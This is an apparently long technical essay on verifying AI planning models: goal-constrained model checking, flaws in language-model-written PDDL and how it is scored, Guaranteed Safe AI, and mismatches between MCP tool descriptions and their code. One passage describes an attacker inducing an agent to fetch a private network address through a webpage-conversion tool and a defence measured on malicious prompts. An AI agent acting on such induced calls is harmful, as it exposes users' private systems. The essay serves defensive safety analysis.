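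PDVer also used constraints to search for violations, but Shrinah and Eder object that its tests don't account for how the property interacts with the original planning goal. Albarghouthi, Baier and McIlraith had earlier proposed making the violation the goal. The new method is goal-constrained because it requires a counterexample to both violate the property and achieve the original planning goal.

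If the planner finds no plan, Shrinah and Eder conclude that every plan for the goal is safe, provided that an ordinary search has already shown that the goal can be reached. This requires a complete planner. They used MIPS-XXL with breadth-first search and let the search finish. With a less thorough search, an engineer would need separate evidence that no plan exists, such as the certificates that Wang and Abdulaziz produce for problems with durations.

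The two methods can disagree because the planner version has no rule that stops a plan at the first goal state. In the faulty waterworks with a running pump as the goal, the model checker finds no counterexample, but the planner can return "open", "start", "close". Afterwards the pump is still running and the valve is closed, so both the goal and the constraint hold. The plan is redundant, since "open" and "start" already achieve the goal. Shrinah and Eder nevertheless state that any plan the planner returns is a valid counterexample. Adding the negation of the original goal as a precondition of every action would make the two methods agree.

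### The Cave Diving experiments

Shrinah and Eder tried both methods on Cave Diving, a model from the 2014 planning competition. Divers enter a cave at its entrance, L₀, swim between connected locations and take photographs. A diver can carry four oxygen tanks, and each swim or photograph uses one up. Divers can leave tanks at a location and collect them later. They can return to the surface only from the entrance, after decompressing. The safety property is that whenever a diver is at an underwater location other than the entrance, the diver or the location must have a full tank.

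The researchers simplified the model to one diver, who could dive more than once, and translated it into Spin's language. They did not verify the translation. The goal was a photograph of the first location, L₁, with the diver back on the surface. They ran four checks:

| Condition on the counterexample | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The diver drowns | Spin and MIPS-XXL | 3 actions: prepare a tank, enter the water, swim to L₁ |
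| The diver drowns, and there is a photograph of L₁ | Spin and MIPS-XXL | 5 actions: prepare two tanks, enter, swim to L₁, take the photograph |
| The diver drowns, and at some point the full goal holds | Spin | 11 actions: prepare four tanks, enter, swim to L₁, take the photograph, swim back, decompress, enter again, swim to L₁ |
| The diver drowns on the way to the full goal | Spin and MIPS-XXL | No counterexample after a complete search |

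The diver runs out of oxygen at L₁ in all three counterexamples. In the longest, the first dive uses three of the four tanks and achieves the goal, and the second dive uses the last one. MIPS-XXL could not have returned this sequence as a plan, because a plan has to end with the diver on the surface.

In response to the first counterexample, a designer could over-restrict the model by forbidding a diver to swim to L₁ on the last tank. The diver may have left a full tank there on an earlier dive and could use it to get back, in which case the rule would exclude a safe plan. A more careful rule would permit the swim if there is a full tank at L₁.

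Shrinah and Eder take the fourth result to mean that the model is safe for this property and goal. But as they describe the model, the result was certain in advance. A diver without oxygen at L₁ can't swim, and the only way to the surface is through the entrance, so no sequence can include that state and later achieve a goal that requires the diver to surface. The goal excludes the fatal plans, but the domain model still permits the diver to drown after three actions.

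Shrinah and Eder call the second check's counterexample unreachable because a legal goal always includes the return to the surface. Yet it satisfies their definition when the goal is only to take the photograph, because it achieves that goal, breaks the rule and has no unnecessary actions. If someone writing a problem file forgot to include the return to the surface, a sound planner could return this plan.

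Two more experiments measured how many states the tools had to examine. The models were sets of counters that actions could raise or lower by one. In the first, with four counters running from 0 to 31, the goal was for one particular counter to reach 14, and the researchers placed the error at each value of that counter from 1 to 31. When the error came before the goal, the goal-constrained search examined more states than a search with no goal, because it had to continue from the error to the goal. When the error came after the goal, the goal-constrained search had to examine every permitted state to show that no valid counterexample existed.

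The second experiment had five counters, each ranging from 0 to 15, and no errors. Spin examined fewer states with the goal than without it because it did not search past the goal, but the difference shrank as the goal moved further away. With MIPS-XXL, the added automaton made the model larger, and the goal-constrained search required more computation than the unconstrained search once the goal was more than three steps away.

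None of these experiments could have shown whether Spin reports detours. A drowned diver never reaches the goal. In the first counter model, every route to 14 passes through every lower value, so an error below 14 occurs in every plan.

### The case for leaving the goal open

A goal-constrained result covers one goal from one initial state. Shrinah and Eder accept this limit because a planner also works on one problem at a time. They suggest repeating the check for each goal, and expect real applications to have few goals. But goals can be combined, so ten locations to photograph give 1,023 possible sets of photographs, each needing its own check from each initial state. If an open-goal search finds that no reachable state violates the property, that one search covers every goal from that initial state, including goals nobody has thought of yet. This matters for a satellite like Earth Observing-1,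 which set its own goals.

Goal-constrained verification can miss unsafe sequences that span successive goals. Suppose the faulty waterworks first receives the goal of a running pump. The planner returns "open" and "start", which the check has correctly found safe. The operators then ask for a closed valve, and the planner returns "close". Together, the two plans carry out "open", "start", "close", the sequence that the first check dismissed because no planner would return it. A second check from the new starting state would have caught the problem, but only if the engineers had foreseen that combination of state and goal. Onboard planners that keep revising their plans make such combinations harder to list.

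Plans can also stop halfway, as happened in the deadlock on Deep Space 1. If a diver's plan stops just after the photograph, the diver is still underwater, though the goal required a return to the surface. The goal-constrained check has tested the property in every state up to that moment, so the interruption alone doesn't violate it. But the check doesn't cover what happens next, because the rest of the plan may no longer be possible and any new plan has a different starting point.

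The choice therefore depends on how far the safety argument can rely on the goal. A goal-constrained check is more relevant if the goals are few and fixed, something checks that every problem file states them completely, and plans run to the end. A system that accepts new goals, replans often or can be stopped midway needs the open-goal check, at least for irreversible harm.

Engineers can also run the open-goal search before the goal-constrained one. If the open-goal search finishes without finding a violation, a goal-constrained search from the same state is unnecessary. If it does find one, the goal-constrained search can show whether the planner might reach a violation on its current task, which helps engineers decide what to repair first. A counterexample that doesn't reach the current goal may still reveal a missing precondition.

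Shrinah and Eder also recommend putting the safety property into the model as a PDDL3 constraint. A sound planner that supports such constraints then cannot return a plan that violates the property in the model, whatever the goal. Margaret Smith and colleagues considered adding such a constraint in 2005, but the PDDL of the time could not express it. *SLoSa* also writes hard safety requirements for robots as PDDL3 constraints, but its verifier applies them only after it has a complete executable plan.

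Shrinah and Eder compare the constraint to a firewall and warn that it hides errors in the model without removing them. In the faulty waterworks, a planner with the constraint would stop the pump before closing the valve. But the precondition would still be missing from "close", and the danger would return if someone reused the action schema with a planner that does not support constraints.

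## World models written by language models or learned from data

Engineers wrote the planning models for Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 by hand, and specialists reviewed them. A language model can now write a PDDL model from a page of text, and a conventional planner then uses that model to search for a plan. Researchers adopted this approach because language models often made mistakes in long plans, while a conventional planner follows its model exactly.

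### From text to plan

A language model turns a description in ordinary language into a domain file, a problem file or both. A planner such as Fast Downward then searches for a plan, and VAL can replay the plan against the files.

A language model that plans directly may choose an impossible action or stop short of the goal. A sound planner returns only plans that can be carried out and reach the goal in the world model it searches. But if the language model that wrote this world model misinterpreted the text or left something out, the planner treats the mistake as fact.

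Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, describe a typical case. A robot arm has to move coloured rings to pegs of the same colour. The description doesn't mention that the arm can't take a ring from under another one, and language models often fail to infer it. In PDDL, the faulty action could look like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?r - ring ?p - peg)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (on-peg ?r ?p) (gripper-empty))
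  ; missing: (clear ?r), meaning that no ring lies on top of ?r
  :effect (and (holding ?r) (not (on-peg ?r ?p)) (not (gripper-empty))))
```

In one of their problems, the red ring starts on the pink peg, the green ring on the yellow peg and the blue ring on the red peg. With the missing precondition restored, the arm has to clear the blue ring off the red peg before placing the red ring there, and the shortest plan has 12 actions (move, pick, move and place for each ring). Without the precondition, the arm can put the red ring on top of the blue one and then pick up the blue ring, which saves a move because the arm is already at that peg. A planner that minimises the number of actions will therefore always choose this 11-action plan, in which the arm tries to pull a ring out from under another. The file still parses, and VAL accepts the plan.

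### Parsing, solving and executing

Most of the measures researchers have used to judge generated PDDL would miss this fault. The weakest measure is whether the file parses. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stronger one for its benchmark, which is whether a planner can produce a working plan from the file.

Solvability is a poor test of safety because removing a precondition never makes a plan impossible, as long as the other preconditions and the goal don't depend on something being false. A model that permits too much is usually easier to solve than a correct one. *Using SMT Solvers to Validate Models for AI Problems* (Arusoaie and Pistol, 2019) uses a logic solver to test whether a model has a valid goal state and whether a path leads to it. Arusoaie and Pistol tried this on the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals cross a river,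 and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a shore where there are missionaries. Both faults they planted made the rules too strict. If they had deleted the outnumbering rule instead, both tests would still have passed.

Laule and colleagues go further and execute each plan in a separate simulation with the correct rules. Their system, PDDLCoder, lets a language model write, check and edit both files until it is satisfied. On 106 problems in four domains, with the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash, it gave these results:

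| Outcome | Full system | Without the plan reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The PDDL does not parse | 0 | 3 |
| The planner finds no plan | 2 | 2 |
| The planner finds a plan, but the plan fails in the simulation | 9 | 28 |
| The plan works | 95 | 73 |

The plan reviewer is another call to the language model. It reads the description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that make no sense. Without this review, the success rate on the ring problems fell from 93% to 40%. The nine failures may slightly overstate the faults in the models, because another language-model step translates each plan into the simulation's own action names. When Laule and colleagues gave that step correct plans, about 2% of the translated plans failed.

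The pipeline doesn't always outperform direct planning. The same language model solved 74.5% of the problems when asked to reason step by step and write the plan itself, while two earlier systems that write PDDL solved 45.3% and 34.9%.

The simulation tests only one plan per problem, so the faulty ring model counts as a success if the planner happens to move the blue ring first.

### The 24.8% to 34.2% figure

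Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL on one benchmark are semantically correct. They warn that verifying a model with wrong preconditions and effects gives false assurance.

The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which the language model receives the correct domain file and writes only the problem file (the objects, the initial state and the goal). The figures therefore don't measure preconditions or effects. The two ends of the range also come from different systems. GPT-4o got 24.8% right with no examples or extra training, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, got 34.2% right after the researchers trained it on the task.

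Planetarium strictly defines when a problem file is correct. Different files can describe the same problem. In a world with two blocks, the goal "b1 is on b2" already implies that b2 is on the table, that nothing is on b1 and that the robot's hand is empty, so a file that lists all four facts means the same as a file that lists only the first. To compare two files, the program first adds every fact that must be true in any reachable goal state. It then turns each file into a graph of objects and facts and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. Zuo and colleagues proved that this method accepts two files exactly when they describe the same problem.

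Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but under a quarter were correct by this standard. Many of the errors were less alarming than that sounds. The language models often added object types that the supplied domain file didn't use, probably because they remembered other versions of the same domains.

The range is now out of date even for problem files. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran several language models on about 60 Planetarium problems each, with up to two rounds of repair:

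| Language model | Correct without an example | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The two stronger models were already above 93% on their first attempt, so most of the improvement came from the language models, not the repairs. Accuracy was also high when language models translated only goals. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally, and each model translated more than 92% of them correctly.

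The error rate is much less certain for problems with durations and numerical quantities. GPT-5.5's files for these problems passed all of Rosa and colleagues' automatic checks at least 96% of the time, but matched the reference file in only 7% to 13% of cases. The comparison for these problems requires the same facts and the same quantity to optimise, so a mismatch may be a harmless difference in wording.

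One of those automatic checks was a second language model acting as a critic. Rosa and colleagues inspected by hand 24 of its verdicts from the runs with GPT-4.1-mini and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. Repairs based on such feedback can make a file worse. On one set of problems, repairs raised the share of files that passed the checks from 40.0% to 41.7%, but the share that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7%.

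### Whole domain models

A safety rule expressed as a precondition belongs in the domain file, which is harder to write because the text rarely states every condition. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 101 domains. They described each action only in general terms, such as "allows the robot to move from place to place", and left the language model to infer the preconditions and effects.

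The F1 score for preconditions combines precision (P), the proportion of generated preconditions that are in the reference, and recall (R), the proportion of the reference's preconditions that the language model generated. It is calculated as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6 out of 100 on its first attempt and 65.0 after three rounds of correcting syntax errors.

Files that don't parse seem to count as zero, which lowers these averages. Since 72.3% of DeepSeek-R1's first attempts parsed, the average among those files would be about 80. After the corrections, 89.1% parsed, and their average would be about 73. So the files that parsed only after their syntax was fixed would have had worse preconditions than average.

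A more basic flaw of the F1 score for safety is that it penalises a missing precondition about as much as a superfluous one, which can at worst block a good plan. The faulty ring action permits an impossible plan, but it has three of the four correct preconditions and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.86. A version with all four and one needless extra would score 0.89. Hu and colleagues examined one language model's errors by hand and found that most were missing preconditions or effects. They also asked a language model to find such errors, but its judgements agreed with human annotators' only slightly more often than chance.

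Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use a measure that does separate the two kinds of fault. They generate up to 100 plans for a problem from the reference model and up to 100 from the generated model, and use VAL to test each set against the other model. The score is the average of two proportions:

score = ½ × (share of the reference's plans that work in the generated model + share of the generated model's plans that work in the reference)

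A low first share means that the generated model forbids plans it should allow, and a low second share means that it allows plans it should forbid. Suppose the generated model accepts every plan from the reference, but the reference rejects 40 of 100 plans sampled from the generated model. The score is then ½ × (1 + 0.6) = 80%. A safety check should report the 60%, which the average hides. A model could score 50% even if the reference rejected every plan sampled from it.

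Oswald and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of eight domains. GPT-5-mini produced a world model with a perfect score in 17 of 160 runs without feedback, and in up to 35 with feedback. The smaller GPT-5-nano did better, with 30 perfect scores without feedback and up to 46 with it. Both were small language models even when they came out in 2025, and stronger ones did much better on problem files, so these numbers probably understate what current systems can do. A perfect score is also based on a sample, so it would miss a fault that appears only in plans outside the 100, or only with more objects than the five test problems contain.

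### Proving that two models are equivalent

*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) tries to prove that two domain models are functionally equivalent for every possible set of objects, instead of sampling plans. Two models are functionally equivalent if they can be used to solve the same planning problems, even by different steps.

The tool, D-VAL, first uses a planner to look for redundant actions, which are actions whose overall effect can also be achieved by a sequence of other actions. After removing these from both models, it uses a logic solver to try to match the facts of one model to those of the other, regardless of their names, so that the remaining actions correspond. If the solver finds a matching, the models are equivalent. D-VAL finished each of 75 comparisons, based on 13 competition domains, in less than 43 seconds.

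D-VAL works only if both models have the same number of kinds of fact and use only a basic part of PDDL, without numbers or durations. If a model has two actions with the same effects, D-VAL may be able to prove that the models are equivalent but cannot disprove it.

Shrinah and colleagues write that equivalent models satisfy the same functional requirements. This is true of requirements about which states can be reached, because an unsafe state can be the goal of a planning problem. For example, a plan can reach "pump running, valve closed" in the faulty waterworks model but not in the correct one, so the two models are not equivalent.

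Two models that D-VAL finds equivalent can still differ on requirements about the route a plan takes. Suppose that visitors to a laboratory must pass through an airlock. One model has two actions, "enter the airlock" and "go from the airlock into the laboratory". Another adds a third, "go straight in". Both models can solve the same problems, and D-VAL would remove the third action as redundant. But only the first model guarantees that nobody enters the laboratory without passing through the airlock. If the second model is the generated one, a proof of equivalence would not reveal the shortcut.

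If a reference permits something dangerous, a perfect copy permits it too, so any measure that compares a model with a reference can miss the danger. A language model that reproduced the storage-compartment fault in the Rovers model would get full marks against that reference, and one that corrected the fault could lose marks. Testing for equivalence is useful after engineers have checked the reference against the safety requirements by other means, for instance to confirm that a faster version of a safe model can still reach only the same states.

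Most real projects have no reference model, because engineers who already had a correct domain model wouldn't need a language model to write one.

### Forbidden plans as tests

Even without a reference model, engineers can often say that a particular plan should work or should be impossible. They can use these plans as tests, just as programmers test code on inputs with known correct outputs. VAL replays each plan against the model. The model is too strict if VAL rejects a plan that should work, and too permissive if VAL accepts one that should be impossible.

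*Model repair* means changing a faulty model until it meets such conditions, preferably with as few changes as possible. Pascal Bercher, Sarath Sreedharan and Mauro Vallati reviewed the field in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* in 2025. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, also from 2025, Songtuan Lin and colleagues presented a method that uses forbidden plans as well as permitted ones.

The waterworks shows why both kinds are needed. The valve starts closed with the pump off, and the faulty "close" action lacks the condition that the pump is off. An engineer supplies one forbidden plan:

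- *Forbidden:* open, start, close

A repair has to make at least one of the three steps impossible. It could add the right condition to "close", but it could equally give "start" a condition that nothing satisfies. The forbidden plan would then fail, and the waterworks would never pump again. So the engineer adds a plan that must work:

- *Permitted:* open, start, stop, close

Now "open" and "start" have to stay possible, because they happen in the same states in both plans. Only "close" happens in different states. The valve is open in both, but the pump is on in the forbidden plan and off in the permitted one. If the repair may only add preconditions, only "pump off" separates the two cases, and this is the condition the modeller forgot. A repair that may also change effects has other options, such as making "start" close the valve and "stop" open it again, but these need more changes.

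If two pumps are on the same pipe, this repair could have the same gap as the original PDDL schema for closing a valve, and neither test would reveal it. A list of forbidden plans covers only the accidents that someone thought of. A model checker can extend the list, because each counterexample it finds is a forbidden plan that engineers can keep as a test for later versions of the model.

Oswald and colleagues give language models feedback of both kinds, but take it from the reference model. Some messages report that a plan that should work has failed, and at which step. These can reveal only that the generated model is too strict. Other messages use *landmarks*, which are sets of actions from which every correct plan must include at least one. If a plan from the generated model includes no action from a landmark, the model allows a shortcut that it shouldn't.

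If a waterworks starts with the valve open and the pump running, and the goal is to close the valve, "stop" is a landmark. The faulty model's one-step plan, "close", skips it. The feedback would be that a plan for this problem must include "stop", with no mention of which precondition is missing. With GPT-5-mini, random landmark messages led to 35 perfect models and random messages about failed plans led to 31, a difference too small to show that one kind is better. But landmarks have the practical advantage that an engineer without a reference model could write some of them down, since people usually state such a rule as "stop the pump before you close the valve".

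### Models learned from demonstrations

A planning model can also be learned from recordings of robots. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that picks out key frames from robot videos. For each pair of successive frames, a vision-language model names the action and proposes its preconditions and effects. A language model then cleans up the resulting PDDL and writes five test problems. If a planner solves fewer than three of them, the language model uses the planner's messages to revise the domain. It also checks the plans for steps that violate common sense.

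Successful demonstrations contain only permitted plans, so they have the weakness shown in the waterworks example. If operators stopped the pump before closing the valve in a thousand recordings, they may have been following a rule or a habit. The test problems can't show which, because a model without the rule solves at least as many of them. Evidence for the rule has to come from another source, such as a record of a failure or a person who knows about pumps.

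This system at least outputs PDDL, which an engineer can read and search. Many learned world models are neural networks that predict what follows from an action in a given situation. They have no written preconditions, so an engineer can't inspect them or add a missing one. Engineers can run such a model many times and look for predicted accidents, but there are usually too many situations to list, and a run without accidents may only mean that the network never learned to predict them.

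### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2024, proposes a framework for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model. The framework has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

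This is the same arrangement as a model checker, a safety property and a PDDL model, but on a much larger scale. The guarantee likewise fails if the world model omits a detail such as the spring on the waterworks valve.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much reason people have to trust them. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Learned models that generate explicit hypotheses about causes and effects rank higher, and people can test these hypotheses by checking whether the system gives enough weight to established scientific models. Explicit models that human experts have fully audited come next, followed by models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top level, the specification would hold in every possible world, so the choice of world model would not matter. By this ranking, a PDDL file that specialists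 have reviewed line by line is a better basis for a guarantee than a neural network that predicts more accurately on average.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for many of the most important threats, such as what a new molecule does in a human body, nobody has a model detailed enough to prove anything useful, or the measurements to put into it. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to this and other criticisms in 2025. She argues that the model only has to be good enough for the setting in which a system works, with its uncertainty stated, and doesn't have to cover the whole world.

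The reply seems right for settings like a waterworks. A model can be wrong in detail and still support a guarantee if it allows for more than can actually happen, for instance by letting the power dip at any moment. But this works only for uncertainty that somebody has recognised. Allowing for power dips at any moment would not account for a spring that nobody knew was there, and most of the relevant mechanisms for the molecule in Dickson's example may be similarly unknown.

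In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as programme director. The original plan divided the work into mathematical languages and tools for writing world models and specifications, machine learning to help experts build the models and produce the proofs, and trials in practical settings such as energy and transport. Each guarantee would cover only a particular application, and a simpler backup controller would take over if the real system stopped behaving as the world model predicted.

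## Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol: do they match what the tools do?

An agent built on a language model usually gets its information about software tools from short specifications written by the tools' developers, not from a PDDL file. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for such specifications. A *server* offers tools, for example to delete a file or book a flight. A *host*, the application in which the user works, fetches the list of tools, gives it to the language model and forwards the model's calls to the server. The part of the host that communicates with the server is called the *client*. The language model receives the specifications but not the code behind them, so it depends on them as a planner depends on its domain model.

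### What the agent knows about a tool

The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026. Its page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lists the fields of a tool specification. For the waterworks, a tool that closes valves could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "close_valve",
  "description": "Closes a valve in the waterworks.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "valve": { "type": "string" } },
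    "required": ["valve"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "idempotentHint": true }
}
```

The *input schema* gives the format of the arguments, and the *annotations* are optional hints about the tool's behaviour. Compared with a PDDL action schema, the specification lacks the two parts that matter most for safety:

| PDDL action schema | MCP tool specification |
|---|---|
| Name | Name |
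| Parameters and their types | Input schema |
| Precondition | No field, though the description may state it in prose |
| Effect | No field, though the description may state it in prose and four optional hints indicate its general character |
| No counterpart | Output schema (optional), the format of the data the tool returns |

The output schema describes only what a tool returns to the agent, not the tool's effects. For example, a tool that deletes a customer's record might return only the word "done".

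The input schema can't express most preconditions either. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, since July 2026 developers may use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, a language for describing data formats. They can therefore require that `valve` be one of three names, or that one argument be present whenever another is. But these conditions apply only to the call itself, so the schema can't require anything about the state of the waterworks, such as that the pump is off.

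In one of the standard's own examples, an agent creates a shopping basket with one tool and adds items to it with another. The advice is to state in the first tool's description how long a basket lasts, such as 24 hours without activity, so a precondition of the second tool is written in English in the description of the first.

PDDL also specifies that a fact stays the same unless an effect mentions it. MCP has no such rule, so if the description of `close_valve` doesn't mention the pump, a reader can't tell whether the tool affects it. An engineer who turns tool descriptions into a model for checking has to decide how to treat these omissions. It is convenient to assume that nothing else changes, but the engineer may not have read the tool's code to confirm this.

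MCP tools can also accept less restricted arguments than PDDL actions, including any text. Fox and Long kept numbers out of PDDL's parameters partly because numeric parameters could give infinitely many ground actions. The MCP standard's example tool `execute_sql` takes a database query, which might read a table or delete it, so no single effect describes the tool.

### Four hints about behaviour

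The annotations include four yes-or-no hints. The protocol's maintainers explained them, and the values to assume when they are missing, in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post in March:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
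| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true |

Two of these, read-only and idempotent, correspond to simple statements about effects. Let γ(s, a) be the state that results from action a in state s. A read-only action satisfies γ(s, a) = s in every state. An idempotent action satisfies γ(γ(s, a), a) = γ(s, a), so a second call changes nothing more. A model checker could use both statements if they were true, but neither identifies which facts an action changes or when the action is allowed.

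The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reference page for the protocol's C# library, *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it can't trust. The maintainers left each client to decide how much weight to give annotations, and they observe that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust. But even a trustworthy developer can set an annotation wrongly, and installing the server doesn't test for that.

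Few hosts act on `destructiveHint`. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, used AI agents to trace the code of 41 open-source hosts and development kits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the program either asked the user before every ordinary call or didn't ask at all. Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool was annotated as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings of a host with a destructive tool, the call would still go ahead without approval because of such an annotation. Including the destructive tools that their search program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. Some of these annotations may be right, since the study labelled a few reversible actions as destructive.

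Even accurate hints would leave out information that agents need. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, consider an agent that pays an invoice and gets no reply. If it pays again, it may pay twice. If it carries on, the invoice may stay unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. The agent could safely repeat the same call if `idempotentHint` were accurately set to true, but no hint covers how to find out what happened or how to undo it. They list eight kinds of failure in the external effects of tool calls, and find that the annotations can't fully express what is needed to prevent any of them.

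### How much developers fill in

Three surveys in 2026 counted annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected the specifications of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) took a random sample of 400 servers from the official registry, all installed through the package service npm, and could start 195 of them. Trofimov and Novikov queried every remote server in the registry and got tools from 4,838 of them.

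| Survey | Tools | With at least one annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Shi and colleagues | 1,856 | 17.5% (325 tools) |
| Afsar | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | 98,291 | 74.0%, or 52.8% without one publisher |

The samples differ too much to show a trend. In the largest, a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. A filled-in hint may also carry no information, since `destructiveHint` does not apply to read-only tools. Only 12.9% of the tools had an applicable value for `destructiveHint`, and 3.1% were annotated as destructive.

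Output schemas were also rare in Yang Shi and colleagues' sample, where 234 of the 1,856 tools had one. About 65% of the descriptions covered only the tool's basic function, another 28% included some condition on its use, and 7% mentioned security restrictions or misuse. So only about a third contained anything like a precondition, although 77% of the tools had conditions in their parameter descriptions.

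One tool in the study was described as "Convert a webpage to markdown" and took the page's address as its argument. An attacker could induce an agent to pass it the address of a private page on the server's own network. The developer tried to fix this by requiring that the address start with "http" or "https" and not be private. These requirements would be preconditions in PDDL, but the developer put them in the code, where the language model can't see them. A user later pointed out that attackers could get around the new check.

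Yang Shi and colleagues added the missing warnings to descriptions and had the language model review its own calls. The attack success rate on 792 malicious prompts fell to 0.13%. However, the warnings affect only the language model's choices, and the tools' code still accepts the same calls. If an engineer copied such a warning into a formal model as a precondition, the formal model would rule out calls that the real tool permits.

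Other tool descriptions are wrong. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts defects in the descriptions of 10,831 servers into 18 types. It found wrong meanings for parameters in 3,449 servers, no description of the returned value in 3,093, and repeated tool names in 73%. When a language model chose among servers that do the same job, a server whose description met the study's quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. The standard includes accuracy, but a language model that can't see the code can't check accuracy directly, so a well-written false description might be chosen just as often.

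### Comparing descriptions with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often a tool's description and code disagree. They count the name, input schema and prose together as the description. Let Φ stand for what a tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claimed ≠ Φ_actual, or Ψ_actual ⊄ Ψ_claimed.

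Under the second condition, a description must list every effect the tool has, but it may also list effects that never happen. A safety check can tolerate these extra effects unless a plan relies on one of them. For example, deleting a file is dangerous if the agent wrongly believes another tool has backed it up. The first condition covers this case.

The researchers divide the mismatches into seven types, which they illustrate with a tool for finding local files by name:

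| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | The description includes cloud storage, but the code searches only local files |
| Different function | The code deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | The description is only "process local files" |
| Undeclared use of resources | The code first indexes the whole disk |
| Undeclared change of state | The code gives everyone permission to change the folder |
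| Undeclared data leak | The code uploads the search term |

Their program, DCIChecker, finds each tool in a server's source code and extracts its description. It then gathers the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, any sensitive operations such as network requests, and the project's own functions called from it, up to three levels deep. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the description with the code twice, first to judge whether they are consistent and then to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even about the type of mismatch, the model is prompted a third time to weigh the reasons given for each.

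DCIChecker examined 2,214 servers written in Python and flagged 1,907 of their 19,200 tools because their descriptions didn't match what they do. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no usable description. Overclaimed functions were the most common type of mismatch, at 35.4%, and the three kinds of undeclared effect together made up 24.8%.

To validate DCIChecker, the researchers examined 400 tools by hand, 200 that it had flagged as inconsistent and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were not. The researchers report a precision of 96% and a recall (the share of real mismatches that the program finds) of 97%. But this recall applies only to a sample in which half the tools were flagged. In the full set, DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If 2.5% of the passed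 tools were inconsistent, as in the sample, it missed about 380 and its recall was nearer 83%. This estimate is based on only five misses, so the sample is compatible with a recall anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

The count of 775 servers is more likely too low than too high. The study's figures imply that 427 of them had only one flagged tool. If 4% of those flags were wrong, about 17 servers would drop off the list, but the missed tools would probably add more servers than that. The count covers only Python servers, though, and many of the mismatches would make an agent fail at its task without causing harm.

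### A PDF converter that uploads its input

Yutao Shi and colleagues found a tool described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (recognition of text in images). Its code sends the file to an external service. The researchers classify this partly as an overclaim because they read the description as saying that the conversion happens locally. The word "local" could describe only the file, but either way the description omits the upload.

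Suppose that a company's rule is that confidential files never leave its computers, or G ¬∃f (confidential(f) ∧ sent-outside(f)). An engineer writes the tool as a PDDL action:

```
(:action convert-pdf
  :parameters (?f - file)
  :precondition (on-disk ?f)
  :effect (and (has-markdown ?f)
               (sent-outside ?f)))  ; in the code, not the description
```

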